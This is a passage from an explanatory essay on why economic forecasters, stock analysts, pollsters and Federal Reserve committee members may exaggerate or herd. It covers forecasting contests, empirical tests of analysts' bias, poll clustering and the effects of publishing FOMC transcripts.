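In the earlier growth example, the prior is 2 percent, the economist's signal is 4 percent, and both are equally precise, so her honest forecast is 3 percent. If her rivals are all honest and she publishes 3.1 instead of 3, her chance of being right falls by only about 1 percent, because a bell curve is nearly flat at its top. But about 10 percent fewer rivals would be right at 3.1 than at 3, because honest forecasts cluster around 2 percent. She therefore gains by raising her forecast until it reaches 4 percent, her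 raw signal. She is only 37 percent as likely to be right there as at 3, but she would share the prize with only 22 percent as many people.

Her rivals reason the same way. Once they spread out too, she has less to gain from moving away from the prior. Ottaviani and Sørensen found an equilibrium in which everyone gives her signal the weight

C = (√(t² + 4nt) − t) / 2n

and gives the prior the rest. This weight is always larger than the honest one, t / (t + n), and always smaller than 1. In the growth example it is 0.618, so the economist publishes 3.24 percent. Compared with publishing 3, she is about 5 percent less likely to be right but shares the prize with about 10 percent fewer people.

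Forecasters with weaker evidence exaggerate it more. In an honest forecast, the stock analyst with the talkative suppliers would give her signal a weight of 0.20, but in a contest she would give it 0.39 and publish $2.39 instead of $2.20. If economists knew almost nothing beyond the prior, their honest forecasts would all be close to 2 percent, but their contest forecasts would vary about as much as growth, with a standard deviation of one point.

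With only a few contestants, a forecaster can have an incentive to move toward a rival's forecast. Suppose the economist has one rival, who has already published an honest forecast of 2 percent. The rival's signal must also have been 2 percent, so the economist lowers her own estimate to about 2.7. If she publishes that estimate, she will win 72 percent of the time, but a number just above 2 will win 88 percent of the time, because she then wins whenever growth is higher than her rival's forecast. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite a 1980 model by Steele and Zidek in which the second of two forecasters has a similar, clear advantage.

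### Worse forecasts, better averages

Exaggeration makes forecasts less accurate. In the growth example, the average squared error rises only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.53. For the stock analyst, it rises by about 23 percent.

A reader who knows how the forecaster exaggerates can subtract the prior of 2 from 3.24, divide by 0.618 and add the prior back to recover her signal of 4 percent. To do this, he has to know how precise the signals are. Someone who takes the contest forecast at face value will expect growth to be 0.24 points higher than he should. But when a forecaster wants to protect her reputation for having good signals, she hides how strong her signal was, and nobody can recover it.

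The contest makes the average of all the forecasts more accurate. Suppose growth will be 4 percent. Honest forecasters each give half the weight to the prior of 2 percent, so their forecasts average 3 percent. Averaging cancels the errors in their signals but not the pull of the prior. Contest forecasts average 3.24 percent, which is closer to the truth. With very many forecasters and independent errors, the average squared error of the consensus falls from 0.25 to about 0.15.

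### Who gains from publicity?

Forecasters in a contest may disagree even if they all know the same things. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) assume that economists have the same information and agree on how likely each outcome is. In their model, heavy users of forecasts track each forecaster's accuracy, while occasional users go to whoever did best last time.

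Suppose 20 such forecasters agree that growth has a 50 percent chance of being 2 percent and a 25 percent chance each of being 1 or 3 percent. If all of them forecast 2 percent, each can expect 2.5 percent of the publicity. Anyone who switched to 3 percent would have a 25 percent chance of getting all of it. They keep switching until ten forecast 2 percent, five forecast 1 percent and five forecast 3 percent, when each can expect 5 percent of the publicity. A reader would think the forecasters disagreed widely about the economy, even though all 20 hold the same beliefs.

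Employers also care about accuracy, some more than others. In the model, forecasters whose pay depends mostly on accuracy make forecasts near the middle of the range, while those whose pay depends mostly on publicity make extreme ones.

In an earlier version of the paper, written at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Laster and colleagues tested this on the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*. The newsletter honours its most accurate forecaster at an annual dinner, and the title can bring useful publicity. After Lawrence Meyer's nomination to the Federal Reserve Board in February 1996, newspapers noted that his firm had twice produced the newsletter's top forecast. The study used 1,197 forecasts of the next year's economic growth that 129 firms made in the December issues from 1976 to 1995.

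Laster and colleagues expected industrial companies to stay closest to the consensus, since they use forecasts mainly for their own planning, and independent consultants to stray furthest, since they depend on attracting clients. The average distance from the consensus was 0.37 percentage points for industrial companies and 0.82 for independent forecasters. Banks were also close to the consensus, while econometric modelling firms and securities firms fell in between. The type of employer explained about 10 percent of the variation in distance but less than 1 percent of the variation in whether a forecast was above or below the consensus, so independents were not simply more optimistic or pessimistic than the rest.

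The independents made the most unusual forecasts and had the largest errors, which suggests that they gave their own views too much weight. Different evidence alone should not produce this pattern, because honest forecasters should stray far from the prior only when their evidence is strong, and strong evidence should make them accurate.

They may have done so sincerely. Over the whole period, the consensus beat all but one of the 38 firms with long enough records. Four firms beat it in the first half and ten in the second, but none beat it in both. Anyone who wanted only to be accurate could have stayed close to the consensus. Tilman Ehrbeck and Robert Waldmann, who studied forecasts of interest rates, suggested that overconfidence keeps forecasters from doing this. That could explain the errors, but not why consultants should be so much more overconfident than economists at industrial companies.

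Laster and colleagues also mention a "Rolodex hypothesis", named after the card index on a journalist's desk. Journalists who want a range of opinions may call the same well-known pessimist every year, whether or not he was right last time. He would then gain publicity just by being extreme. He would stay on the same side of the consensus year after year, while a forecaster trying to win a contest could switch sides.

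### Older and bolder

Lamont's *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (2002) examines whether forecasters change as they age. If only accuracy mattered, age should not affect how far a forecaster strays from the others. If reputation matters, forecasters could become bolder or more cautious with age, as in the rival theories about fund managers.

Lamont used the forecasts that *Business Week* publishes under the forecasters' names at the end of each year. According to *The University of Chicago Magazine*, his sample ran from 1971 to 1992 and included forecasts of unemployment, gross national product and consumer prices from 118 economists and 15 econometric models. He found that forecasters became more radical as they grew older and more established. They also became significantly less accurate, because radical forecasts tended to be worse.

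Older fund managers were also less conventional, but they might have had better information. That explanation is unlikely for older economists, because Lamont found that their forecasts were less accurate. Career concerns that weaken with age could explain why older economists feel free to dissent, but not why dissenting made them less accurate. An economist who stopped worrying about her reputation and gave her honest forecast should become more accurate. The older economists seem instead to have exaggerated their disagreement with other forecasters, as they would if they knew their own ability and wanted to show it, or if they cared more about publicity.

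Their employers may partly explain this. Laster and colleagues report that Lamont also found unconventional forecasts among economists whose firms are named after them. Such firms gain directly from their founders' fame, and the founders are probably older than the average bank economist.

### Does anonymity make forecasters honest?

If forecasters exaggerate for publicity, they should stop when nobody can see who made which forecast. Some surveys withhold names for this reason. The Livingston Survey has done so since 1946. The Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs each quarter with about 40 forecasters, also withholds names. Dean Croushore wrote in 1993 that anonymity lets an economist forecast "what she really believes will happen".

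Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, repeated Lamont's test on the Philadelphia survey and got contradictory results, which Stark thought a difference in method between the two surveys might explain. Lamont's survey prints forecasters' names, and the Philadelphia survey doesn't. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite Stark's work as confirming that forecasters in anonymous surveys face similar incentives to those in public ones, although the conflicting results may at first seem to suggest that older economists exaggerate only in public.

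Economists might face similar incentives in anonymous and named surveys because they give the same answers to both. Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, present evidence that economists who answer the anonymous Philadelphia survey also take part in surveys that print their names, and send the same forecast to both for convenience. If so, withholding names in one survey has little effect on the forecasts economists give, and we can learn little about the effect of publicity by comparing the surveys.

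Gemmi and Valchev therefore looked for exaggeration within the anonymous survey. Each quarter, forecasters can see the average forecast from the quarter before. A forecaster who wanted to stand out would give that average less weight, and her own evidence more weight, than accuracy requires. Gemmi and Valchev found this pattern. Forecasters also gave too little weight to newly published economic statistics, but to a lesser degree. That difference is consistent with a wish to stand out, because the earlier average also shows what rivals are likely to say.

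Gemmi and Valchev then applied the same test to the forecasts that the Federal Reserve's staff prepare for its own decisions. The Federal Reserve keeps these forecasts secret for five years, so its staff have little to gain from standing out. They found no sign that the staff gave any kind of information too much or too little weight.

This is better evidence than comparing two surveys of the same people, but the staff differ from private forecasters in other ways. They produce one forecast as a team, and colleagues may correct each other's overconfidence. A single series of forecasts also contains less data than a survey of 40 people, so a bias of the same size would be harder to detect.

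The main rival explanation is psychological. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2018), in *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that individual forecasters typically overreact to news. Gemmi and Valchev argue that if this were a general psychological tendency, forecasters would also overreact to public news, but they underreact to it. This is weaker evidence against Ehrbeck and Waldmann's suggestion, since forecasters who are overconfident in their own judgement would also neglect what everyone else thinks.

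These patterns may not even be stable. Eva and Winkler, two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, argue that a real bias should predict forecasters' errors in later data. They found that the statistical relationships in this literature often failed to do so.

If Gemmi and Valchev are right, surveys give a misleading picture of what economists think. They estimate that economists' true expectations differ from one another by 20 to 80 percent less than their published forecasts do. They also estimate that exaggeration makes the consensus 30 to 100 percent more precise than the average of true expectations would be. In the growth example, exaggeration likewise moved the consensus from 3 percent to 3.24 percent, closer to the actual growth of 4 percent.

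### The people who saw it coming

The public often judges forecasters by one famous success, such as predicting a crash. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued in 2010 that such a success can be a sign of poor judgement. They derived this from a model and found support in laboratory experiments and in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists. Forecasters who had correctly predicted more extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate overall.

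The growth example shows how this can happen. Suppose all forecasters have equally precise signals, but half are honest and the other half publish their raw signals, ignoring the prior. Growth turns out to be 4 percent, and the press praises everyone who forecast more than 3.5 percent. An honest forecaster publishes such a number only if her signal is above 5 percent, which has a 16 percent chance of happening. A forecaster who publishes her raw signal needs one above only 3.5 percent, which has a 69 percent chance. So about four in five of the praised forecasters ignored the prior, although over many years the average squared error of those who publish raw signals is twice that of the honest forecasters.

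A correct bold forecast can also be a sign of skill. An honest forecaster whose signals had a standard deviation of half a point instead of one would have predicted the same boom 60 percent of the time. Whether a success suggests skill or poor judgement depends on the ratio of skilled forecasters to reckless ones. An employer can tell them apart by looking at all their forecasts, including predicted booms that never came.

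### Contests with many questions

Other contests are run to find good forecasters or good forecasts rather than to provide newspaper content. The Good Judgment Project ran tournaments on world politics, and the website Kaggle runs competitions in data science. Contestants usually give probabilities on many questions, and the one with the highest total score wins the prize.

Probability forecasts are often scored by the squared gap between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster believes a recession has a 30 percent chance. Her expected penalty is 0.21 if she reports 30 percent and 0.30 if she reports zero, so if she were paid according to her score, she would report 30 percent. But a contest rewards only the best score. Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler showed in 2007 that forecasters who want to maximise their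 chance of winning report probabilities that are too extreme.

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, work out the simplest case. One forecaster knows that an event has a 30 percent chance of happening, while her only rival has no information and thinks the chance is 50 percent. In equilibrium, the informed forecaster reports zero, and her rival tosses a coin to decide whether to report zero or 100 percent. The informed forecaster wins 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if she had reported 30 percent. Her rival wins 40 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent if he had honestly reported 50 percent.

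Monroe and colleagues show that asking many questions needn't remove this problem, although many organisers believe it does because luck then matters less. They also show that the best forecaster may distort her reports in the opposite direction, and compare this to sport, where trailing teams take long shots and leading teams slow the game down.

Suppose a contest has 30 two-outcome questions. On each, the informed forecaster knows which outcome has a 70 percent chance, while her rival always reports 50 percent. If she honestly reports 70 percent, she beats him only if the likelier outcome occurs on more than 60 percent of the questions, because she loses more points to him on a miss than she gains on a hit. If she reports 60 percent instead, that threshold falls to 55 percent, and her chance of winning rises from 88 to 96 percent (counting a tie as half a win). Monroe and colleagues call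 this *hedging*.

They prove that hedging can remain worthwhile however many questions there are. For example, if each question's likelier outcome has a 90 percent chance and there are at least 32 questions, reporting 70 percent throughout beats any nearly truthful plan when the rivals are nearly truthful. But the gain can be tiny. With 32 such questions, an honest forecaster would win more than 99.9 percent of the time against a rival who reports 50 percent. In the example with 70 percent chances, with 100 questions she would have a 98 percent chance of winning if she is honest and 99.9 percent if she hedges. A forecaster who cared even slightly about accuracy for its own sake might not hedge.

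Hedging makes the forecasts harder to use. In the growth contest, everyone exaggerates by the same proportion, so a reader can correct for it. Here, the leaders may report overly moderate probabilities while those behind report overly extreme ones, and a reader may not know which forecasters think they are ahead.

Monroe and colleagues also found that two contestants will be nearly truthful if each believes she could win and is uncertain enough about both her opponent's quality and the outcomes. Adding questions can eventually leave the weaker contestant with no hope of winning, so organisers can't make a contest honest just by making it longer. They could instead admit only contestants of similar ability, but they would already need to know something about who is good.

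### What honest contests cost

Jens Witkowski and co-authors designed a contest, first published in 2018, in which forecasters do best by reporting honestly. The organiser holds a separate lottery for each question, and forecasters with better scores on that question have a better chance of winning it. Whoever wins the most lotteries takes the prize. With two contestants, the better scorer's chance of winning a lottery is 50 percent plus half the difference between their scores.

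If the forecaster who thinks a recession has a 30 percent chance faces a rival who reports 50 percent, she has a 52 percent chance of winning the lottery by telling the truth and a 47.5 percent chance by reporting zero. Her chance now depends on the size of the difference in scores, not just on who is ahead, so she has no reason to gamble or to protect a lead. This holds over many questions if she doesn't think the answer to one affects the answer to another.

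The drawback is that luck plays a much bigger part. The better forecaster knew far more than her rival but won the lottery only 52 percent of the time. If every question were like this one, the organiser would need about 1,700 questions to have a 95 percent chance of picking the better forecaster, compared with about 60 in an ordinary contest where both contestants were honest. With more contestants, better scores affect each lottery even less. A sponsor may also find it hard to explain why the person with the highest score did not win a prize.

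Paying every forecaster according to her score would remove the incentive to gamble on an unusual forecast. But the sponsor would have to pay many people instead of one, and the payments would work only if forecasters cared more about the money than about coming first. Economists who answer newspaper surveys are not paid. They take part for the publicity, so they would have less reason to reply if the newspaper stopped naming a winner.

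## Stock analysts: telling herding from agreement

Stock analysts compete for prizes and publicity much as economic forecasters do, but researchers can also follow analysts' careers. Analysts at brokerage houses write research for clients who trade shares. A typical analyst follows about ten companies and publishes a forecast of each company's earnings per share and a recommendation such as "buy" or "sell". A commercial database called I/B/E/S collects the forecasts, with codes for the analyst and her employer. Researchers can use it to compare thousands of analysts' forecasts with what the companies later earned, and to see which analysts stopped forecasting.

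### What happens to young analysts who stand out

Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts and, at a given level of accuracy, over bold forecasts, meaning ones far from the consensus. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus, published later and revised their forecasts more often.

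Chevalier and Ellison found much the same among fund managers. Prendergast and Stole had predicted the opposite, that the young would be impetuous. These findings don't show that employers dislike dissent, because an employer can have a good reason to prefer the more cautious of two equally accurate analysts.

Suppose everyone expects earnings of $2.00 a share and the company earns $2.40. One analyst forecast $2.30 and another $2.50, so each missed by 10 cents. If both forecast honestly and moved one fifth of the way from $2.00 to the figure their private evidence suggested, the cautious analyst's evidence suggested $3.50 and the bold one's $4.50. The bold analyst's evidence was almost twice as far from the truth. An employer who judges analysts by the quality of their evidence, as the evaluator does in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, will therefore prefer the cautious one. The employer learns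 more from a single forecast when the analyst is new and has few earlier forecasts to judge.

In her master's thesis, *How Does Past Forecast Behavior Affect Analysts' Employment Outcome?*, Marcelino (2015) repeated the analysis for American analysts from 1983 to 2013. She counted analysts as having lost their jobs if they stopped appearing in the database, as about 345 did each year. Among analysts with similar accuracy and experience, bold ones were again more likely to leave, but the effect was smaller than in the earlier study. It weakened after 2003, when regulators and the largest investment firms reached a settlement over conflicts of interest.

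An analyst who leaves the database may not have been fired. Marcelino assumes that analysts at brokerage houses rarely leave for jobs at investment funds. If funds did hire the boldest young analysts, her data would wrongly count them as having lost their jobs.

It may also matter whether a bold forecast is high or low. Hong and Kubik, in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus had better careers. When an analyst covered companies whose shares her firm had helped to sell, her career depended less on accuracy and more on optimism. So a brokerage may welcome a forecast well above the consensus but dislike one well below it. An analyst who responds to that preference is trying to please a client rather than to look able.

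### Predictable errors

None of these career studies shows that young analysts herd. Young analysts may just have weaker evidence than their older colleagues, in which case their honest forecasts would also be closer to the consensus. Analysts who read the same company reports will make similar forecasts without copying anyone. If a factory burns down shortly before the end of the year, every analyst's forecast will be too high, even if they all worked independently.

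To find herding, a researcher has to compare what an analyst published with what she honestly expected. Nobody else can see her expectation, but the pattern of her errors over many forecasts reveals it. As the first section explained, an honest forecast can't be used to predict its own error. Ottaviani and Sørensen work out how forecasts that aren't honest should correlate with their errors (forecast minus outcome). An analyst who shades toward the consensus publishes high forecasts that aren't high enough and low ones that aren't low enough, so the correlation is negative. If she exaggerates instead, her high forecasts are too high and her low ones too low, so the correlation is positive.

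With bell-shaped distributions, the size of the bias is easy to calculate. Write *h* for the honest weight on the analyst's private evidence and *w* for the weight she actually uses. For every cent that her forecast is above the consensus, it will be too high by an average of

1 − h / w

cents. If *w* is smaller than *h*, this is negative and her forecast is too low. The analyst with the talkative suppliers has an honest weight of 0.2 and honestly expects $2.20. If she uses 0.4 and publishes $2.40, then half of the 40 cents by which she differs from the consensus is exaggeration.

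An analyst can pass this test and still hide how strong her evidence was, as the growth forecaster did.

### Counting overshoots

In *Do German security analysts herd?*, Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues (2008) warn that regression-based tests can give wrong results when analysts share information, when an unexpected shock hits many companies at once, or when analysts are generally too optimistic. Analysts and companies may also define earnings differently, so the forecast and the reported figure may not measure the same thing.

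Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, designed a test to withstand these problems. They take all the forecasts that were above the consensus when the analyst published them, and find the share that also turned out to be above actual earnings. They then take all the forecasts that were below the consensus, and find the share that turned out to be below actual earnings. The score is the average of the two shares.

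An honest analyst's forecast is as likely to be too high as too low, whether it is above or below the consensus, so her score should be 50 percent. A herding analyst shifts her forecast from her best estimate toward the consensus, so she overshoots less than half the time. If she exaggerates instead, her forecast is further from the consensus than her best estimate, and she overshoots more than half the time. The table shows the results both tests would give for the analyst whose suppliers' hints point to $3.00, if she treats all her evidence the same way.

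| Weight on her own evidence | Forecast she publishes | Average error of such a forecast | Her score over many forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (herding) | $2.10 | 10 cents too low | 42% |
| 0.20 (honest) | $2.20 | none | 50% |
| 0.48 (exaggerating) | $2.48 | 28 cents too high | 69% |

German forecasts from 1998 show why the score averages two shares. That year, 83 percent of all forecasts were too high. Of the forecasts above the consensus, 86 percent were higher than actual earnings, which on its own would look like extreme exaggeration. But only 18.5 percent of the forecasts below the consensus were lower than actual earnings. The bad year raised the first share and lowered the second, and their average was 52 percent.

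Because the score is an average, large shocks hide both herding and exaggeration. If a year is so bad that every forecast is too high, the score is exactly 50 percent however the analysts behaved. Naujoks and colleagues call the test conservative for reasons like this, meaning it is more likely to miss a bias than to indicate one that isn't there.

Comparing forecasts with reported earnings can still mislead. If companies adjust their accounts to match what analysts predicted, the forecasts influence the earnings they are compared with. Analysts who always predicted last year's earnings plus a small adjustment would also appear to be herding when they were only being lazy. Naujoks and colleagues checked their German data for this second problem and found no sign of it in the sample as a whole.

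### Exaggeration in the data

Bernhardt and colleagues applied the test to American analysts' forecasts from 1989 to 2001. They found that the analysts systematically overshot the consensus in the direction of their private information, which is the opposite of herding.

Eric Zitzewitz had reached the same conclusion in 2001 using regressions on American forecasts from 1993 to 1999. He estimated that analysts exaggerate their differences with the consensus by a factor of about 2.4 on average. In the last row of the table, which uses this factor, an analyst whose honest forecast is 20 cents from the consensus publishes one that is 48 cents away.

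Naujoks and colleagues used Bernhardt and colleagues' test on 77,279 forecasts of German companies' annual earnings from 1994 to 2005. The score, which is not the share of forecasts that were exaggerated, was 58.3 percent overall and above 50 percent in every year. If every analyst were in the same position as the one with the talkative suppliers, the overall score would mean that each published about $2.31 instead of $2.20.

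During the bubble of the late 1990s, the German analysts also exaggerated their differences from the consensus when they made forecasts for companies on the *Neuer Markt*, the stock exchange segment for young technology firms. Many people blamed the bubble on analysts following one another. The analysts may well have been far too optimistic as a group, but they weren't shading their forecasts toward the consensus.

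Some European results differ. Werner De Bondt and William Forbes found strong herding among British analysts from 1986 to 1997. Naujoks and colleagues point out that the study's method was vulnerable to the problems that the overshooting test avoids, so the difference may come from the method rather than the country.

Ottaviani and Sørensen see the American results as support for their contest theory, in which forecasters exaggerate because a lone winner gets all the attention. But neither test can distinguish deliberate exaggeration from sincere overconfidence. An analyst who overestimates how reliable her sources are will overshoot just as often as one who wants to be noticed.

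Competition doesn't clearly explain the pattern either. In Germany, the score was 56 percent for the companies with the fewest analysts and 61 percent for those with the most, which could mean that analysts try harder to stand out when they have more rivals. Bernhardt and colleagues found the opposite relationship in America.

Another finding suggests that analysts want to please. Chen and Jiang, in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, also found that analysts give their private information too much weight, especially when their forecast is more favourable than the consensus. An analyst who wanted only to stand out could do so equally well in either direction, so the imbalance fits better with Hong and Kubik's finding that brokerages reward optimism.

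### Can analysts conform and exaggerate at once?

Employers seem to punish young analysts for boldness, yet analysts on average are bolder than their evidence justifies. Both findings can be true because Hong and colleagues compared young analysts with older ones, while Bernhardt and colleagues compared analysts' published forecasts with their honest ones.

Suppose two analysts both expect earnings of $2.20 when the consensus is $2.00. The younger one publishes $2.25 and the older one $2.50. The younger analyst is closer to the consensus, which fits what Hong and colleagues found, and both will overshoot more often than not, which fits what Bernhardt and colleagues found. The threat of dismissal may restrain the younger analyst's exaggeration without removing it, in which case career concerns would make her forecasts more honest.

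Other evidence on career stage fits this account but doesn't prove it. In *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, Clement and Tse (2005) call a forecast bold if it is above both the consensus and the analyst's own previous forecast, or below both. They found that analysts were more likely to be bold if they had more experience, had been more accurate in the past or worked for a larger brokerage, and less likely if they followed many industries. Experienced analysts may be bolder because they have less to fear, or because they have better evidence and more reason to trust it.

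Clement and Tse also found that bold forecasts were more accurate. Bold analysts could still be exaggerating, because an analyst who exaggerates good evidence can beat one who honestly reports poor evidence. Suppose a bold analyst's evidence has a standard deviation of 50 cents, while an honest analyst's has a standard deviation of $1. The honest weight on the better evidence is 0.5. If the bold analyst uses 0.7 instead, her typical error is about 38 cents, compared with about 45 cents for the honest analyst. Using the honest weight would have reduced her error slightly, to 35 cents.

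In Germany, Naujoks and colleagues found no relationship between experience and exaggeration. But an analyst who changed employers appeared in their data as a new person, so some of the analysts they counted as beginners had already worked as analysts elsewhere.

In *Tournaments of Financial Analysts*, Yin and Zhang studied analysts competing for promotion and for a place in the annual rankings of star analysts between 1991 and 2007. Analysts who were behind partway through the contest were more likely than those ahead to become bolder in the remaining time. The effect was stronger near the end of the contest and among inexperienced analysts.

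That last result is compatible with Hong and colleagues' findings, because an inexperienced analyst can be cautious for most of her early career and still take risks when poor accuracy has put her job in danger. At that point, one more bold forecast adds little to the danger and might save her job.

Analysts can also conform by waiting. Suppose a nervous newcomer publishes only after everyone else has. By then, the consensus already contains most of what anyone knows, so her honest forecast will be close to it. She would pass both statistical tests, because her forecast is honest when she makes it, but investors would get her evidence late. Hong and colleagues found that inexperienced analysts publish later, which is consistent with this, although beginners may simply be slower.

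The German scores are also lower at the end of the sequence. The second and third analysts to forecast a company's earnings for the year scored about 56 percent, while the last scored 52 percent, barely distinguishable from the 50 percent expected of honest forecasts. Naujoks and colleagues caution that analysts' general optimism also changes over the year and may pull the later scores toward 50 percent.

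### Recommendations

An analyst who disagrees slightly with the consensus about earnings can publish a slightly different number. With recommendations, she has only a few ratings to choose from, and no single figure later shows who was right. Since analysts can't stand out by being closest to that figure, they have less to gain from exaggerating their disagreement with the consensus. It is in recommendations that researchers find signs of herding.

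Ivo Welch's 2000 study is the best known. According to Naujoks and colleagues, Welch found that changes in analysts' recommendations were related to the prevailing consensus, and that after one analyst changed her recommendation, the next two tended to change theirs in the same direction. The later analysts may have been copying the first or learning from her, or all three may have been reacting to the same news.

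Jegadeesh and Kim (2010), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, used share prices to test for herding. If analysts like to conform, one who moves toward the consensus may have little new evidence, while one who moves away from it must have had enough evidence to overcome her reluctance. Investors who understand this should react more strongly to the second analyst, and Jegadeesh and Kim found that they do. According to Emory Business' *Analysts might herd but don't trample investors* (2011), the two researchers think this reaction partly makes up for analysts' herding, so commentators shouldn't be too quick to blame herding for the market's troubles.

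Prices can't show why the analysts conformed. Those who moved toward the consensus may have been catching up with public news already in the share price, in which case investors had no reason to react and reputation played no part. But two other results suggest that reputation may have mattered. Herding was more common when analysts already agreed closely about a share, which is when a lone dissenter would be most visible, and it was more common at larger brokerages.

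Clement and Tse found that analysts at larger brokerages made bolder earnings forecasts. So working for a large firm seems to go with boldness in earnings forecasts and conformity in the other kind of report. The two studies define herding differently, which may account for some of this. But if the difference is real, analysts aren't conformists or exaggerators by temperament, since the same person may exaggerate when the outcome will show who did best and conform when it won't.

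### What an award changes

Reputation usually comes with experience, ability and a good employer, so its own effect is hard to isolate. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* tries to do so by comparing award-winning analysts with runners-up of similar ability. Winning an award suddenly raises an analyst's reputation, while her skill stays about the same.

The method is called *difference-in-differences*. Suppose, using invented numbers, that winners' forecasts were 10 cents from the consensus before the award and 14 cents afterwards, while runners-up went from 10 cents to 11. Whatever moved the runners-up, such as a more uncertain market, presumably affected the winners too, so the award would account for 3 cents of the winners' 4-cent increase.

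Overall, the results were consistent with the study's prediction that experts with a high reputation herd less. Marcelino's thesis offers some separate support for one reason, that a bad outcome harms them less. She looked at the analysts whom fund managers and other investors vote into *Institutional Investor* magazine's yearly rankings, and found that they were less likely than other analysts to lose their jobs over a poor record.

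Graham found the opposite among investment newsletters, where writers with high reputations were more likely to follow Value Line. He compared different writers, who may have differed in many other ways, whereas the award study follows a change in the same person's standing. The award study is therefore the better guide to the effect of reputation itself, at least for analysts. But an award also brings attention from clients and perhaps better access to companies' managers. If winners gain new evidence this way, they would move away from the consensus even if they didn't care about their reputations.

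Analysts who conform less are not necessarily more honest. If the average analyst already exaggerates how much she disagrees with the consensus, an award that removes her fear of standing out could make her forecasts worse.

### When clustering does show herding: election polls

Agreement among stock analysts doesn't prove that they are herding, because honest analysts may also agree. Honest pollsters' results should vary more, because each pollster questions a different random sample of voters. Pollsters should also report what their own samples show, even if other polls make them doubt it, whereas analysts should combine their own evidence with what everyone already believes.

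The laws of sampling set the least spread that a group of simple random polls should show. With two candidates and no undecided voters, the standard deviation of the lead is

2 × √(p(1 − p) / N)

where *p* is one candidate's true share of the vote and *N* is the number of people in the sample. In a tied race, this is 4.5 percentage points for a poll of 500 people, 3.2 for one of 1,000 and 2.2 for one of 2,000.

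Suppose ten pollsters each question 1,000 people just before an election that is exactly tied. Each poll has a 47 percent chance of showing a lead of less than two points for either candidate. The chance that all ten do so is about one in 1,800. Ten such polls would be good reason to suspect that some pollsters had adjusted an odd result or decided not to publish it.

But real polls aren't simple random samples. Many pollsters adjust their results so that the sample matches how the whole electorate voted last time. Suppose the last election was also tied and 95 percent of each side's voters will vote the same way again. The adjustment corrects for a sample with too many of one side's past voters, so the only random error left comes from how many of each side's voters in the sample have changed their minds. The standard deviation of the lead falls from 3.2 points to 1.4, and the chance that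 all ten polls show a lead of less than two points rises from one in 1,800 to about one in five.

The minimum spread depends on how pollsters adjust their samples, so a reader who uses the simple formula may accuse honest pollsters of herding. A pollster who tries several methods and publishes the result closest to other polls is herding, but her published figures may look the same as those of an honest pollster who settled on her method before seeing the results.

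Herding can make an individual poll more accurate, since the average of other polls is usually a better guide than one sample. But it makes the average of the polls less accurate. The average of ten independent, unadjusted polls of 1,000 people each has a standard deviation of one point. If nine of the pollsters copied the first, the average would have a standard deviation of 3.2 points, the same as a single poll.

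## The Federal Reserve's policy committee: what publishing the transcripts did

Researchers can compare what experts say in private with what they say in public by studying the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. They can't do this with stock analysts and pollsters, who publish under their own names. Until late 1993, nearly all the committee's members believed that no outsider would ever read what they said to one another, but after that they expected that anyone could.

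The committee has 19 members: seven governors in Washington and the presidents of the 12 regional Federal Reserve Banks. They meet eight times a year. All 19 join the discussion, but only 12 vote at any one time. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Members thought the tapes were used only for that, but the staff had also typed nearly verbatim transcripts and kept a copy.

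According to Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, most committee members learned in a conference call on 15 October 1993 that there was a secret archive of meeting transcripts. Congressman Henry Gonzalez was then pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that publicity would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The Federal Reserve soon agreed to release the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later did the same for new ones.

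Economists treat the publication of the transcripts as a natural experiment, because an outside event changed one condition much as an experimenter might. The members hadn't asked for the change, and it surprised most of them. The five-year delay also helps economists separate concern for reputation from concern about markets. Investors can't use a remark that old to predict the next interest rate decision, but it can still affect the speaker's reputation.

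### Seeing the advice or seeing the result

Holmström's model of career concerns gives a reason to expect that publishing the transcripts would improve advice. The more clearly outsiders can see a worker's performance, the more she gains from effort, so a committee member whose remarks will be published should prepare more thoroughly. Hansen and colleagues call this the *discipline effect*.

Andrea Prat showed in 2005 that publicity can also do harm. An expert has a reason to be right if outsiders see the consequences of the expert's choice, but if they also see the choice itself, the expert has a reason to choose what they would expect an able person to choose.

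Suppose a member must recommend either raising interest rates or holding them. Half of members are able and always see which is right. The others tend to miss signs of trouble, so their private signals favour holding nine times in ten, whatever the economy needs. No member knows which kind she is, and everyone initially believes a rise has a 60 percent chance of being right. A member whose signal favours holding then believes holding has a 58 percent chance of being right. If outsiders will learn only whether she was right, she recommends holding.

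If they will also learn what she recommended, they will put the chance that she is able at 0.91 after a correct "raise" but only 0.53 after a correct "hold", because less able members rarely favour a rise. After either mistake, they will put it at zero. On average, she can expect them to put it at 0.38 if she says "raise" and 0.31 if she says "hold", so she recommends a rise even though she thinks it is probably wrong. In equilibrium, every member recommends a rise whatever her signal, and members are right 60 percent of the time instead of 71.

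Bauke Visser and Otto Swank explained in 2007 why a committee might want to show a united front. Suppose there are two members like Ann and Ben, half of all people are able, and able people see the same signal. If outsiders hear the two disagree, they will lower their estimate of each one's chance of being able from 0.50 to 0.33, even before anyone knows who was right, whereas hearing honest agreement would raise it to 0.60. Both members therefore have a reason to settle their differences in private.

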